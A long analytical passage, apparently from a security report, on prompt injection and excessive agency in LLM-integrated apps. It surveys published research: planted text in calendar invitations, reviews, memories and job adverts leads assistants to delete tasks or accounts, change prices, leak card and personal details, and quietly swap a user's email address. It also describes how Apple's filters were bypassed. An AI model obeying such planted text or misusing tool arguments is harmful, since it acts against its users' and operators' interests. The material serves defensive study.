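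The name "data poisoning" can mislead because it usually means corrupting the data a model learns from, as it does in the risk list that includes OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. In Apple's example, the model's training is unaffected and only a value in one call is wrong. "Changed action" and "changed argument" are plainer names.

A changed action is often easier to notice than a changed argument. Someone who asked for a summary and finds a photo missing knows something went wrong. With a changed argument, the app does what the user asked, but in the wrong amount or for the wrong person. Suppose the user of the hall's to-do app asks the assistant to share the Repairs list with the new plumber, whose email address is in one of the entries. An outsider has later added another entry with a different address for the plumber. The model correctly calls the share-list tool but passes it the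 outsider's address, and the user then reads that the plumber has access. A request for confirmation would help only if it showed the address and the user knew the right one. A search for planted commands would find nothing, because the entry contains only a false fact.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested how readily models put prohibited values into an otherwise proper tool call. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude models an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call to draft a product offer. The benchmark's rules prohibited all four details, and in 90 of the 120 sessions the prompt included an instruction to limit or avoid their use. Most sessions also included a planted memo stating, with varying insistence, that the offer needed these details. The models copied at least one prohibited value into the arguments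 in 60 sessions, with an average of 3.25 of the four in those sessions.

Stricter instructions helped some models more than others. Under the strictest version, which named all four details and took precedence over any memo, the two DeepSeek models stopped leaking, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. A developer who monitored only the assistant's text would have missed all 26 sessions in which the DeepSeek models leaked, because none of those responses contained the signs the researchers searched for that the model knew it was making an exception.

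Twenty of the 120 sessions contained no memo, and Dong and colleagues don't break the leaks down by how hard the memo pushed, so some of the 60 leaks may have happened without an attacker. The lowest leak rate, 5 of 24 sessions for Claude Haiku 4.5, also makes that model look better than the data support, because the researchers could recover arguments from only 14 of its responses. They captured the calls without running them, and they measured disclosure rather than changes to records. Still, if an outsider can get a model to add someone's income to a call, an outsider could plausibly get it to change a date or a price. Ordinary tool permissions would not prevent either, since they control whether the model may call a tool, not which values it may put in each argument.

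### The attack on the to-do app

The false address works only if the user asks to share a list. An attack that deletes tasks can start from the hall user's harmless request on Monday to check Repairs for anything urgent and put it on tomorrow's list.

The outsider opens the public link and adds an entry to Repairs. In it, they report a loose door handle, then add text aimed at the model, claiming that the hall's tasks are out of date and need clearing. The outsider can't see the private lists and doesn't know any task numbers.

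As before, the model starts by listing Repairs, and the entry about the door handle goes into the prompt with the others. If the model treats the planted text as part of a repair report, it goes on to add the urgent repairs and the attack fails.

If the model follows the planted text, it calls the list-tasks tool again, this time for all lists. This call changes no data and would look ordinary in a log. The app returns the number, title and due date of all 200 tasks. The model then responds with a call to the delete-tasks tool, giving all 200 task numbers.

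This call can pass thorough checks by the app's code because the function exists, the argument has the right format, every number belongs to a task in this account, and the user is signed in. The code then deletes the tasks and returns a confirmation to the model, which might finish by telling the user that nothing on Repairs is urgent. The user does not find out that the tasks are gone until they open a list.

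In this case, the outside attacker only had to describe an aim, and the model found the task numbers and wrote the tool call. With an ordinary app, the attacker would have had to find out how it identifies its records and how to send it a valid command.

### How much one call can delete

The damage depends on what input the delete tool accepts. The to-do app's tool takes one or more task numbers, but its developer could have allowed narrower or broader input.

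| The tool accepts | Most tasks that one call can delete | What the model must do to delete all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One task number | 1 | List the tasks, then make 200 calls |
| Several task numbers | 200 | List the tasks, then make one call |
| Any condition, such as a range of due dates | 200 | Make one call with a condition that fits every task |

With the narrowest tool, an attack that produces one bad call deletes one task. That could still be serious if the task is to replace the dead lamp over the fire exit, but the user can probably recreate it. With the broadest tool, one call can delete every task in the account, and the model doesn't have to look at the tasks first. Some apps go further and let the model write the database query itself.

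The agent loop lets the model call a tool repeatedly, so a limit on each call doesn't limit the whole request. A developer who wants to limit the loss to one task also has to count the calls. However, the app has more chances to detect unusual activity in 200 calls than in one.

Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends tools that do one specific thing, such as reading one type of user setting, over tools that can run any command. A tool's name doesn't always show which kind it is. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a test app whose assistant answers questions about concerts. Its only tool was supposed to fetch event data, but it would fetch any web address that the model supplied. The same server ran an administrative interface that accepted connections only from the server itself, and fetching one of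 the interface's addresses deleted a user's account. An outsider couldn't reach that address, but the assistant could because it ran on the server.

The researchers typed requests that gave the model the deletion address. Five of seven models fetched it in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The ten attempts were in a single conversation, so they are weaker evidence of a model's reliability than ten fresh tests would be. The researchers had also deliberately left out any check on the address. The result is still a clear example of a changed argument turning one action into another, since the model deleted an account by calling its only tool, which was meant for looking things up.

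In another test, fetching the administrative address changed data but returned an empty response. Llama 3.3 fetched it in all ten attempts, Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 in seven each, and the other four models in none. When the attack worked, the assistant had only an empty result to report, so the researchers had to check the server's log to confirm that the request had arrived. An assistant's account of what it did is therefore weak evidence of what changed.

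Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then put a list of permitted addresses in the system prompt and told the model to refuse any other. This stopped every typed attack. They also planted a concert review that falsely claimed the list now included an administrative address holding users' details. Llama 3.3 fetched the details in all ten attempts, up from six without the rules, while gpt-oss fell from five to none. The app's code never enforced the list, which was only text in the prompt, so a stranger's review could contradict it.

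### The confused deputy

In the attack on the to-do app, the model is the confused deputy that David C described, because it uses the user's authority to act for an outsider. The term predates language models, and Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces it to an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

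The customer was allowed to ask for debugging output but not to alter the billing records, so in present terms this was a changed argument. Hardy blames the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when Tymshare extended the compiler's permissions. Nobody would have discovered this without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

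The to-do app's delete function was safe while it ran only when the user pressed a button. It became dangerous when the developer made it available to a model whose prompt also contains strangers' text, even though the function's code did not change and each call still comes from the user's own session.

Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not then have directed the compiler's output to it. This works because the compiler receives the customer's file reference separately from its own, so each can have its own permissions. A model receives everything in one prompt, and there is no dependable record of whose text led to which argument in the call it produces. David C therefore describes LLMs as "inherently confusable" and advises developers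 to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. By that standard, anyone with the link to Repairs could read, delete and share every task in the account.

Android Developers also advises giving the model only the user's own permissions, which prevents it from doing anything the user couldn't do. This protects other people's data but does little for the hall's user, who is allowed to delete all 200 tasks. An outsider who manipulates the model can use that same permission to delete them.

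### Apple's tea app

Developers can anticipate such attacks by building a threat model, an account of what an attacker could want from an app and how they might get it. Apple works through an example for Loose Leaf, the fictional social network for tea drinkers whose assistant organises tea parties. It first traces where the text in the prompt comes from, then considers what an attacker could do with each tool.

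The prompt contains the developer's instructions and the user's request, along with past tea orders, saved recipes, upcoming calendar events and posts from friends. Apple marks the calendar and the friends' posts as untrusted. Anyone can send the user a calendar invitation, and anyone listed as a friend can post anything. Researchers used calendar invitations to get Google's Gemini to delete events and control devices in a home.

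Apple's rule of thumb is to treat any input from an external entity as open to attack. Applied strictly, the rule would cover more of Loose Leaf than the two sources that Apple marks. The app lets friends send each other recipes, so a recipe saved in the user's own collection could contain a friend's text. The assistant also picks guests and teas from friends' profiles, which the friends presumably wrote. Such sources are easy to miss in a real app, because developers know where their data is stored but may have no record of who wrote it.

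Loose Leaf's assistant has four tools. One orders tea, so a manipulated call can cost the user money. An attacker could raise an order from four boxes to forty by changing only the quantity argument. Another tool deletes photos, and unless the app has an undo function, the user loses them permanently.

The posting tool publishes a message that the model has written, which could include private details from the user's calendar. It also fetches new posts from the public feed, which brings more untrusted text into the prompt. One call can therefore both leak data and deliver another injection. Splitting it into two tools would at least let the assistant read the feed without posting.

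Apple borrows Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that the danger is greatest when a system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Apple widens the last part to include any action with a side effect, because an attacker can do damage without receiving anything. A deletion may not require the model to read private data either. If a to-do app's delete tool accepts any condition, a model that has been given only the Repairs list could delete every task in the app.

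### Text stored for a later request

Loose Leaf's remaining tool sets a brewing timer. The model also fills in the timer's optional label, which can contain any text, including offensive content. Without a label, an unwanted timer is a nuisance at worst, and a developer might reasonably let the model set one without asking the user.

Suppose an invitation in the user's calendar contains an injection. While the assistant is planning a party, the injection leads the model to set a timer and write further instructions in the timer's label. The timer itself does no harm. Later the user asks which timers are set, and the app adds the list, including the label, to a new prompt. The model might then follow the instructions in the label and call the tool that deletes photos, even if the new prompt doesn't contain the invitation.

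Apple concludes that letting Siri always create timers without confirmation would be unsafe. Its system considers both the kind of action and the current situation, so creating the same timer can be low-risk in one request and worth checking in another.

The to-do app's add-task tool has the same weakness. The outsider can write only to Repairs, but text planted there could lead the model to add a task to one of the private lists, with instructions in its title. That task remains even if the user later deletes the outsider's entry. If the developer treats Repairs as untrusted and the private lists as safe, the app would then give the model the attacker's text as if the user had written it. Any tool that writes free text for the model to read later, such as a note, a contact's name or a file name, can be misused in the same way. A timer tool that accepts only a number of minutes can't store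 instructions like this.

These attacks work only if the model stores the text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how an attacker might write to an assistant's memory without the model, through cross-site request forgery, an old attack on websites. When someone is signed in to a website, their browser automatically attaches proof of this, usually a cookie, to requests it sends there. A malicious page can make the browser send a request the person never intended, and a badly protected website will accept it.

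In their scenario, the victim is signed in to an assistant that keeps long-term memories, perhaps one built into the browser, and visits the attacker's page. The page makes the browser send the assistant's server a request to save a new memory, which lists the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as the institution's verified payment address, and the server saves it. Days later, the victim asks the assistant for payment instructions, and the app retrieves the false memory and adds it to the prompt. If the victim has asked the assistant to make the payment, the model may pass the attacker's wallet as an argument in the tool call.

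The model isn't running when the server saves the memory, so no prompt injection takes place at that point and better training can't help. A standard check that the request came from the assistant's own pages would. The saved text can also be a false statement instead of an instruction, as with the plumber's address, and training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't necessarily make it reject false statements there.

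Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario by analogy with documented attacks, citing reports about AI browsers, but did not test it. Its success would depend on the assistant's server lacking the usual protection. They recommend that apps record where each memory came from and ask the user to approve important ones.

### A trip for nothing

For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025), researchers at the security company Tenable built and tested a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for creating agents without writing code. They invented the customers and card numbers and stored them in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. The agent could create a booking, send a summary of it, edit it, and look up the prices of extras such as a spa day. Its instructions were meant to limit it to those tasks.

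Acting as the customer, the researchers asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused to answer. When they rephrased the request as a variant of a known injection, the agent gave them a full list with descriptions, which showed that it could edit bookings.

The agent edited bookings with an action called "update item". Tenable had included it so that customers could change travel dates or the number of guests, but it could also write to the price field. Another injection led the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0. This was a changed argument, since editing bookings was part of the agent's job and only the field and its new value were wrong. It was also a direct injection, and the travel company would have been the victim.

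Tenable had been more careful about reading bookings, choosing an action called "get item" over "get items" in the expectation that a customer would see only one reservation at a time. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25 in an ordinary request, with no injection, the agent ran the action several times and returned the card details for all of them in one message. The one-reservation limit applied only to each call, and nothing checked whether the reservations belonged to the person asking.

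Tenable built both the agent and its weaknesses, and it sells a product for finding such weaknesses. It doesn't report how many attempts the price change took, and the test included no payment system that might have rejected a free trip. The test can't show how common the problem is among real travel companies. The finding about the agent's permissions is more useful because it doesn't depend on how easily this model was fooled. A model that misread a customer's message could also have overwritten the price. Tenable advises limiting write access to the fields an agent needs, even if this means splitting up the data store.

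### Excessive agency

OWASP calls this kind of weakness excessive agency, meaning that an unexpected or manipulated response can cause damaging actions because of what the app allows the model to do. The term applies whether the response came from an injection or the model's own error. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For the new edition, OWASP compared experts' rankings with thousands of recorded incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the rankings and incidents agree most clearly on this risk.

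OWASP distinguishes three causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the app doesn't need, such as a document reader that can also delete documents. Excessive permissions means that the tool has too much access to the systems behind it, for example when it only reads database records but connects through an account that can also change them. Excessive autonomy means that the app carries out high-impact actions without anyone approving them.

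Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse because removing either can prevent the same attack. OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through an extension that can also send messages. A malicious email leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could switch to an extension that cannot send messages, or keep the extension and sign in to the mail service with read-only access, so that the service rejects any attempt to send. If the assistant needs to send mail, the developer could reduce its autonomy by having the user review each draft and press "send".

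Tenable's agent had all three problems. It had excessive functionality because its editing action could change the price as well as the dates and guests. It had excessive permissions because it could access every customer's reservation, and it changed a price without staff approval. Letting the agent read only the current customer's bookings would have protected other customers' card details, but the customer could still have set the price of their own trip to zero.

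The to-do app is harder to classify. The model only needed to list and add tasks to handle Monday's request, so the tools for deleting and sharing were excessive. But on Friday the same user might ask the assistant to clear out everything finished that week, which requires the delete tool. A developer who removed that tool to make Monday's request safer would prevent the assistant from handling Friday's, so the app would have to decide which tools to offer for each request, before the model has read anything from Repairs.

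## What happens when the app treats the response as code?

Even if an app offers its model only the tools a request needs, an outsider can still do damage when other software runs part of the model's response as code. A database engine runs queries, a browser runs the scripts in a web page, and a command line runs whatever text it receives. Security researchers call such a component a sink. OWASP uses the term "improper output handling" for passing a model's response to a sink without proper checks.

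The hall's to-do app has avoided this so far because its delete tool accepts only task numbers. If its developer replaced all four of the app's tools with one that runs any database query the model writes, the model could answer questions the developer never planned for, such as how many repairs people reported last winter. It could also delete every other customer's tasks, because its queries would no longer go through code that limits them to one account.

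Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed eight kinds of attack on web applications that an outsider could carry out through a model. They argue that the model usually gives the attacker a way to reach a flaw the app already has, such as a page that displays text without checking it for scripts, rather than creating the flaw. They cite documented cases for five of the attacks and constructed the other three by analogy. If they are right, developers can use many of the fixes that web developers already know, though the claim fits some of the places where apps use model output better than others.

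### A database query

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a small job-advertising website with a chatbot that used the site's database to answer questions. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software.

LangChain puts the user's question into a template that describes the database tables and has fields for a query, its result and an answer. The model fills in the query, and LangChain stops it there because it would otherwise make up a result. LangChain then runs the query, adds the real result to the text and calls the model again to write the answer.

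With LangChain's standard template, attackers could change another user's phone number just by asking in plain English. In all 30 attempts, the model wrote the matching command and the database ran it. Requests to delete the table of users or copy out its contents also worked every time.

The researchers then added an instruction to the template telling the model never to delete or change data, and to write "REFUSE" in place of any query that would. This stopped a short message that told the model to ignore its instructions and delete the table. A longer message that imitated the template's layout still got the table deleted in all 30 attempts.

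The ban failed because it was only more text in the prompt, and the attacker's message made a deletion look like the natural continuation of the prompt. No code checked the result against the ban. LangChain ran whatever was in the query field, over a connection with full permissions on every table. Pedro and colleagues also tried an instruction that limited each user to their own records, but an attacker could get around it by claiming to be someone else. They know of no wording that would provably hold against every message.

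An attacker could also plant text in a job advert without using the chatbot. When another user asked about the jobs on offer, the advert's description went into the prompt with the query result. In one test, the planted text made the chatbot answer that there were no jobs. This worked every time on a version that runs one query per question and 60 percent of the time on an agent that can run several. In another test, the agent replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. It then answered the original question without mentioning the planted advert.

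Five of the seven models the researchers tried were reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot, and most of the attacks worked on all five. The exception was the attack that changed an email address. It failed on GPT-4, and two other models made the change but then revealed it or got stuck repeating it. All these models are now old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques on newer ones. But they didn't try to improve the attacks, so their result shows only that the 2023 versions no longer work well.

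Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, don't help here because the model writes the whole command, leaving no fixed part to protect. The claim about existing flaws also fits this case least well, because a database that runs a valid query from an authorised connection is working properly. The flaw is the decision to let a model write the query.

Pedro and colleagues' simplest fix was to give the chatbot its own read-only database account. This blocked every attack that changed data, regardless of what the model wrote. The hall's app couldn't use a read-only account because it has to add tasks, but its developer could let the account add tasks without letting it delete them.

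These permissions apply to whole tables, so the chatbot could still read other users' records. To prevent that, the researchers wrote code that rewrites each query so that it runs only on the current user's rows. A query for every email address then returns one address, and the change takes about two milliseconds. Neither the permissions nor the rewriting helps against the false answer about jobs, because that attack needs no forbidden query. The researchers therefore used a second model to screen the query results for planted instructions, which added about 0.4 seconds to each answer. They warn that an attacker could fool this model too.

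### A browser view

A web page mixes text to display with instructions for the browser, including scripts. If an app inserts a model's response into a page without marking it as plain text, the browser may run any script the response contains. Web developers call this cross-site scripting, and it was a common flaw long before chatbots.

Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how DeepSeek's chat page ran a script from the chatbot's response instead of displaying it. Rehberger had asked the chatbot to list some well-known test scripts. This let him attack only himself, so he looked for a way for an outsider to attack a user and found that DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis.

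Rehberger prepared a text file containing a disguised script and instructions to restore it, then uploaded the file as a victim might upload one from a stranger. The model gave the restored script as its answer. DeepSeek's chat page inserted the answer into the page as code, and the browser ran it inside the user's signed-in session. The script could read the session token, a value the website uses to identify the signed-in user, because the site stored the token where scripts on the page could reach it. Anyone with the token could take over the account. His script only displayed the token on his own screen, but he notes that it could easily be changed to send the token to an attacker. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after he reported it.

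An attack like this can change app data even if the model has no tools. If the hall's to-do app had the same flaw on its website, a script in the summary of Repairs could send the same request that the page sends when the user presses "delete" on a task. If the app also saved the summary and displayed it to other people, the script could run again for each of them.

Developers usually fix this by encoding the response, which means replacing the characters that begin an instruction so that the browser displays them as ordinary text. A script then appears on the screen as a harmless line of code. This is harder in chat apps because they usually display bold type, lists and links, so the developer has to allow some formatting and remove everything else, and it is easy to miss something. According to *CVE-2025-63872* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, DeepSeek V3.2 allowed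 scripts to run through model-generated SVG, an image format that can contain code. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity. An app that displays responses only as plain text doesn't have this problem.

### Templates and command lines

Web servers often build pages and emails from templates, which contain gaps for details such as a customer's name. A template engine, the software that fills the gaps, can also evaluate small expressions written in them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an app that passed the model's whole response to a template engine as if the developer had written it. An attacker's message led the model to include an expression in the response, and the engine ran an operating-system command on the server when it evaluated that expression.

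In the demonstration, the command only displayed the name of the account it ran under, but an attacker could have chosen a different command. To fix the app, its developer would write the template in advance and pass in the response as the value for one gap in it. The engine would then insert the text without evaluating it as code.

The security company Snyk reported the command-line example in 2025. A program called aws-mcp-server let AI assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud services. It passed the text of each command to the computer's command line, which accepts several commands at once, so an extra command after the permitted one would run as well.

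Such programs often run on a developer's own computer, where an outsider can't reach them directly, but the outsider could put an instruction in a file in a shared code project. If the developer then gave the assistant that file and asked it to list their cloud storage, the model could add the outsider's command to an otherwise normal tool call. The usual fix is to start the permitted program directly and pass each argument separately, so that no shell interprets the text.

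The flaw in aws-mcp-server was in its own code, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's claim suggests, but the assistant made the flaw much easier for a stranger to exploit. Developers who have left a weakness unfixed in an internal program because outsiders can't reach it may have to reconsider once they connect a model to that program.

### The concert assistant

TicketOracle, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's concert assistant, has this kind of internal weakness because its fetching tool can reach an administrative interface that requires no login. Making a server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly is called server-side request forgery.

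The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten attempts per scenario. In four scenarios, the attacker typed a request into the chat and supplied the address to fetch. The four requests were to check whether another program was running on the server, read users' details, delete a user or event, and make a change for which the interface returned an empty reply. In the fifth scenario, a planted concert review contained a request for users' details, and an innocent user triggered it by asking what people thought of the concert. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

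| Model | Find a program | Read details | Delete | Change, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
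| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers the version whose prompt lists the permitted addresses. The table leaves out the typed attacks on that version because none succeeded.

A model's resistance to one attack didn't reliably predict its resistance to another. gpt-oss never revealed users' details to an attacker who typed the request, yet it deleted data every time and revealed the details five times when the request came from a review. The typed request and the review also differed in wording, so the test can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the route. Llama may have done worse under the strict instructions because the review was disguised as an update to the list of permitted addresses, which would seem more relevant once the prompt contained a list.

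The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. Except in the empty-reply scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the model fetched the address and repeated the result to the user, so a model that deleted an account without mentioning it would have counted as resisting. Claude's refusals also shrank over the ten attempts from long explanations to almost single words, which suggests that earlier answers in the shared conversation influenced later ones. Even if the attempts had been independent, a model that gave in a quarter of the time would have refused all ten in about 6 percent of tests.

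The researchers built the flaws into TicketOracle on purpose, so the experiment can show what different models do when an app has them, but not how many real apps let a model fetch any address or delete accounts without a login. The attacker also knew that the assistant had a tool for fetching addresses, and he or she could easily guess the administrative addresses because they followed common naming conventions.

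For a real app, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only a concert's identifier, which the app's code would check and use to build the address. The model then cannot request the administrative interface, whatever the review contains. They also recommend requiring a login for that interface.

### Flaws in published software

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents early evidence that such flaws exist outside deliberately vulnerable apps. The researchers built LLMSmith, a tool that searches the source code of frameworks such as LangChain for paths from the functions that app developers use to functions that execute code. They then tested whether a prompt could exploit each path.

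The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen let an attacker run code on the app's server, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 17 of them. A flaw in a framework can affect every app that uses the same function, so the researchers also tested 51 apps that seemed likely to be vulnerable. They successfully attacked 17, running code on 16 and carrying out SQL injection on the other. Because of how the apps were chosen, this one-third success rate can't be generalised to all apps.

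A newer tool, AgentFuzz, generates prompts and adjusts them until one reaches a sink. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, used it on 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them, including SQL, template and command injection. They confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34. For 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities, they first had to get past the model's refusals or the developer's instructions.

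Liu, Zhang and colleagues noticed that developers often relied on instructions to the model where ordinary code could have checked the input. Microsoft, for example, instructed the model in TaskWeaver to reject requests that posed a security risk, but the researchers still exploited a flaw in TaskWeaver. By contrast, the developers of an agent called Bisheng wrote code that let only certain numbers reach one dangerous function, and the researchers judged that function secure. AgentFuzz found seven vulnerabilities elsewhere in Bisheng, where the developers had evidently been less careful.

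*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components of AI software and found 41, or 1.4 percent, that an attacker could exploit only through a model's behaviour. In 20 of these, the software executed code or expressions that the model had written. Of the rest, seven involved database queries, seven involved tool calls, four involved displaying the response unsafely, and three involved the code that parses it.

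About half of the 41 flaws had the highest severity rating, so the group is small but serious. Ma and colleagues counted only published flaws in open-source components and left out cases where the evidence was unclear. The count is therefore weak evidence about apps that companies build for themselves, such as DeepSeek's chat page.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair these flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. Sixteen combinations repaired none of the flaws in at least one of three groups (queries, tool calls and display). These groups are small, so that may mean failing to repair only four to seven flaws. On average, 72 percent of the repairs passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. For example, blocking every query that a model writes would stop SQL injection, but the chatbot could no longer answer questions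 from the database.

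## What have researchers made widely used assistants do, and how serious was it?

Researchers built the flaws into TicketOracle and Tenable's travel agent, but two other teams attacked assistants that people already had on their phones. One team got Apple's on-device model to produce offensive text in 76 of 100 tests, though these tests didn't involve a real app. The other got Google's Gemini to abuse its user aloud, delete a calendar event, open the windows of an apartment and start a video call. The Gemini tests used the real product but produced no success rates. Both companies have since strengthened their defences, so the results describe the assistants as they were in 2025.

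### Apple's on-device model

RSAC, which runs the security conference of the same name, tested the small language model built into Apple's operating systems. Developers can use this model in their apps through the Foundation Models framework, so the hall's to-do app could be using it. The model runs on the user's device, but apps have to send each prompt through the operating system, which lets Apple check both the prompt and the model's response.

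Apple doesn't publish the details of these checks. According to 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections*, the researchers think Apple most likely runs one filter on the prompt and another on the response, and that the app gets an error if either filter finds unsafe content. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, published in April 2026, describes an attack that combined injected text that took over the model's task with disguised output. The attack got past both filters and the model's own safety training.

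The researchers prepared three collections of text. The first held tasks that an app might give the model, such as changing a text to American spelling. The second held paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the harmless material an app processes. The third held offensive sentences that the researchers wanted the model to produce. For each test, they picked one item at random from each collection, built a prompt, added the attack and called the model through the operating system. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests.

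If the tests were independent, 76 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 67 to 83 percent. The range should be wider if the sentences came from a small collection, because the tests would have reused them and so would not have been fully independent. The range also applies only to prompts like these, which the researchers wrote in full. A real outsider would control only an email or a shared note, and would have to wait for an app to put it in a prompt.

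RSAC measured only whether the model produced offensive text. It argued that an attacker could use the same technique to make the model do anything the app allows, and might reach the health data in the fitness app SmartGym or the family videos in the editing app VLLO, but the 100 prompts involved neither app. The possible harm depends on what the app lets the model do. A manipulated response could open a user's videos if a video editor gives the model a tool for that, but could only produce a bad title if the editor uses the model just to suggest titles. An insult is also easier to cause than a tool call, so the 76 percent is not an estimate of how often an attack on someone's data would work.

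The estimate of how many people were exposed is even weaker. By September 2025, Apple had named several apps that used the on-device model. RSAC estimated a range for these apps' downloads by counting their App Store reviews and assuming that 0.5 to 5 percent of customers write one. It then estimated what share of the downloads were recent enough to include the model, and arrived at 100,000 to 1 million users or slightly more.

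An app with 1,000 reviews would have 200,000 customers if 0.5 percent of them wrote one, but only 20,000 if 5 percent did. The guess about what share of customers write reviews can therefore account for the whole tenfold range. RSAC also left out any app that Apple hadn't named, which makes the estimate too low, and included people whose apps may never have shown the model a stranger's text, which makes it too high. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* correctly reports the figure as a number of users. Moonlock's *Apple Intelligence can be hijacked using prompt injection* misstates it as "up to 1 million apps", which would be a much bigger problem. RSAC's other large figure, at least 200 million, is the number of devices able to run the model, whether or not any app used it.

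RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC had seen no sign that anyone had used the attack against real people. Apple hasn't described the changes publicly, as AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether they stop all attacks of this kind or only the version RSAC reported.

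### An invitation for Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They used only their own accounts and homes. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and has no special training in attacking AI systems.

In most of the attacks, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with planted text in its title. Two of the attacks used the subject line of an email instead, and the researchers list shared documents as a third way to deliver the text. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting and be unaware of its risk, but they give no figures. They also note that the attacker could be a colleague, boss or spouse,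 whom the calendar would already treat as a known sender.

Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. Gemini consists of a main model, which plans the work, and several agents with their own tools for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. Google had taken two precautions: only the main model could start an agent, and each agent passed on only its output, not its working text. But the calendar agent's output was the list of events, including the planted title, so the title reached the main model, which could start any of the other agents. In most of the tests it did so only after the user's next reply, such as "thanks".

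The simplest attacks changed only the assistant's answer. In one, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse that urged the user to commit suicide. In another, Gemini replied to the user's thanks by recommending that they invest in a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter and giving a link. A third invitation led the calendar agent, which had a tool for deleting events, to delete one at random. Nassi and colleagues added false events in the same way.

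Other invitations affected more than the calendar. Some made Gemini's agent for home devices switch on the lights and the boiler and open the windows. On Android phones, Gemini can also open other apps. One invitation made it open the web browser, which started a download and revealed the phone's rough location through its internet address. Another made it open Zoom, which sent live video of the user to a meeting the attacker had set up, although Google had never given the calendar agent access to the camera. The browser could also leak private text, because the web address it opened could contain that text. The researchers extracted the titles of six meetings this way and, in a separate test, the subject of an email.

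Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios, but they don't report new tests for three of them. For false information that persists in Gemini's saved memory, they rely on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger. For phishing, they reason that the Kickstarter link could have led to a fake sign-in page instead. The third is a worm, an attack that spreads by itself. It would extend the email test by collecting addresses from the victim's email and sending the same planted text to each of them, but they don't describe running it.

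The researchers recorded videos of their attacks but give no success rates. A video shows that an attack worked at least once, but not whether the calendar agent deleted an event on every attempt or on one in twenty. Even one success is evidence against the belief the paper sets out to refute, that attacks on working AI products take expert knowledge, costly hardware or inside access. But one success is much less useful for judging how worried to be about the next invitation.

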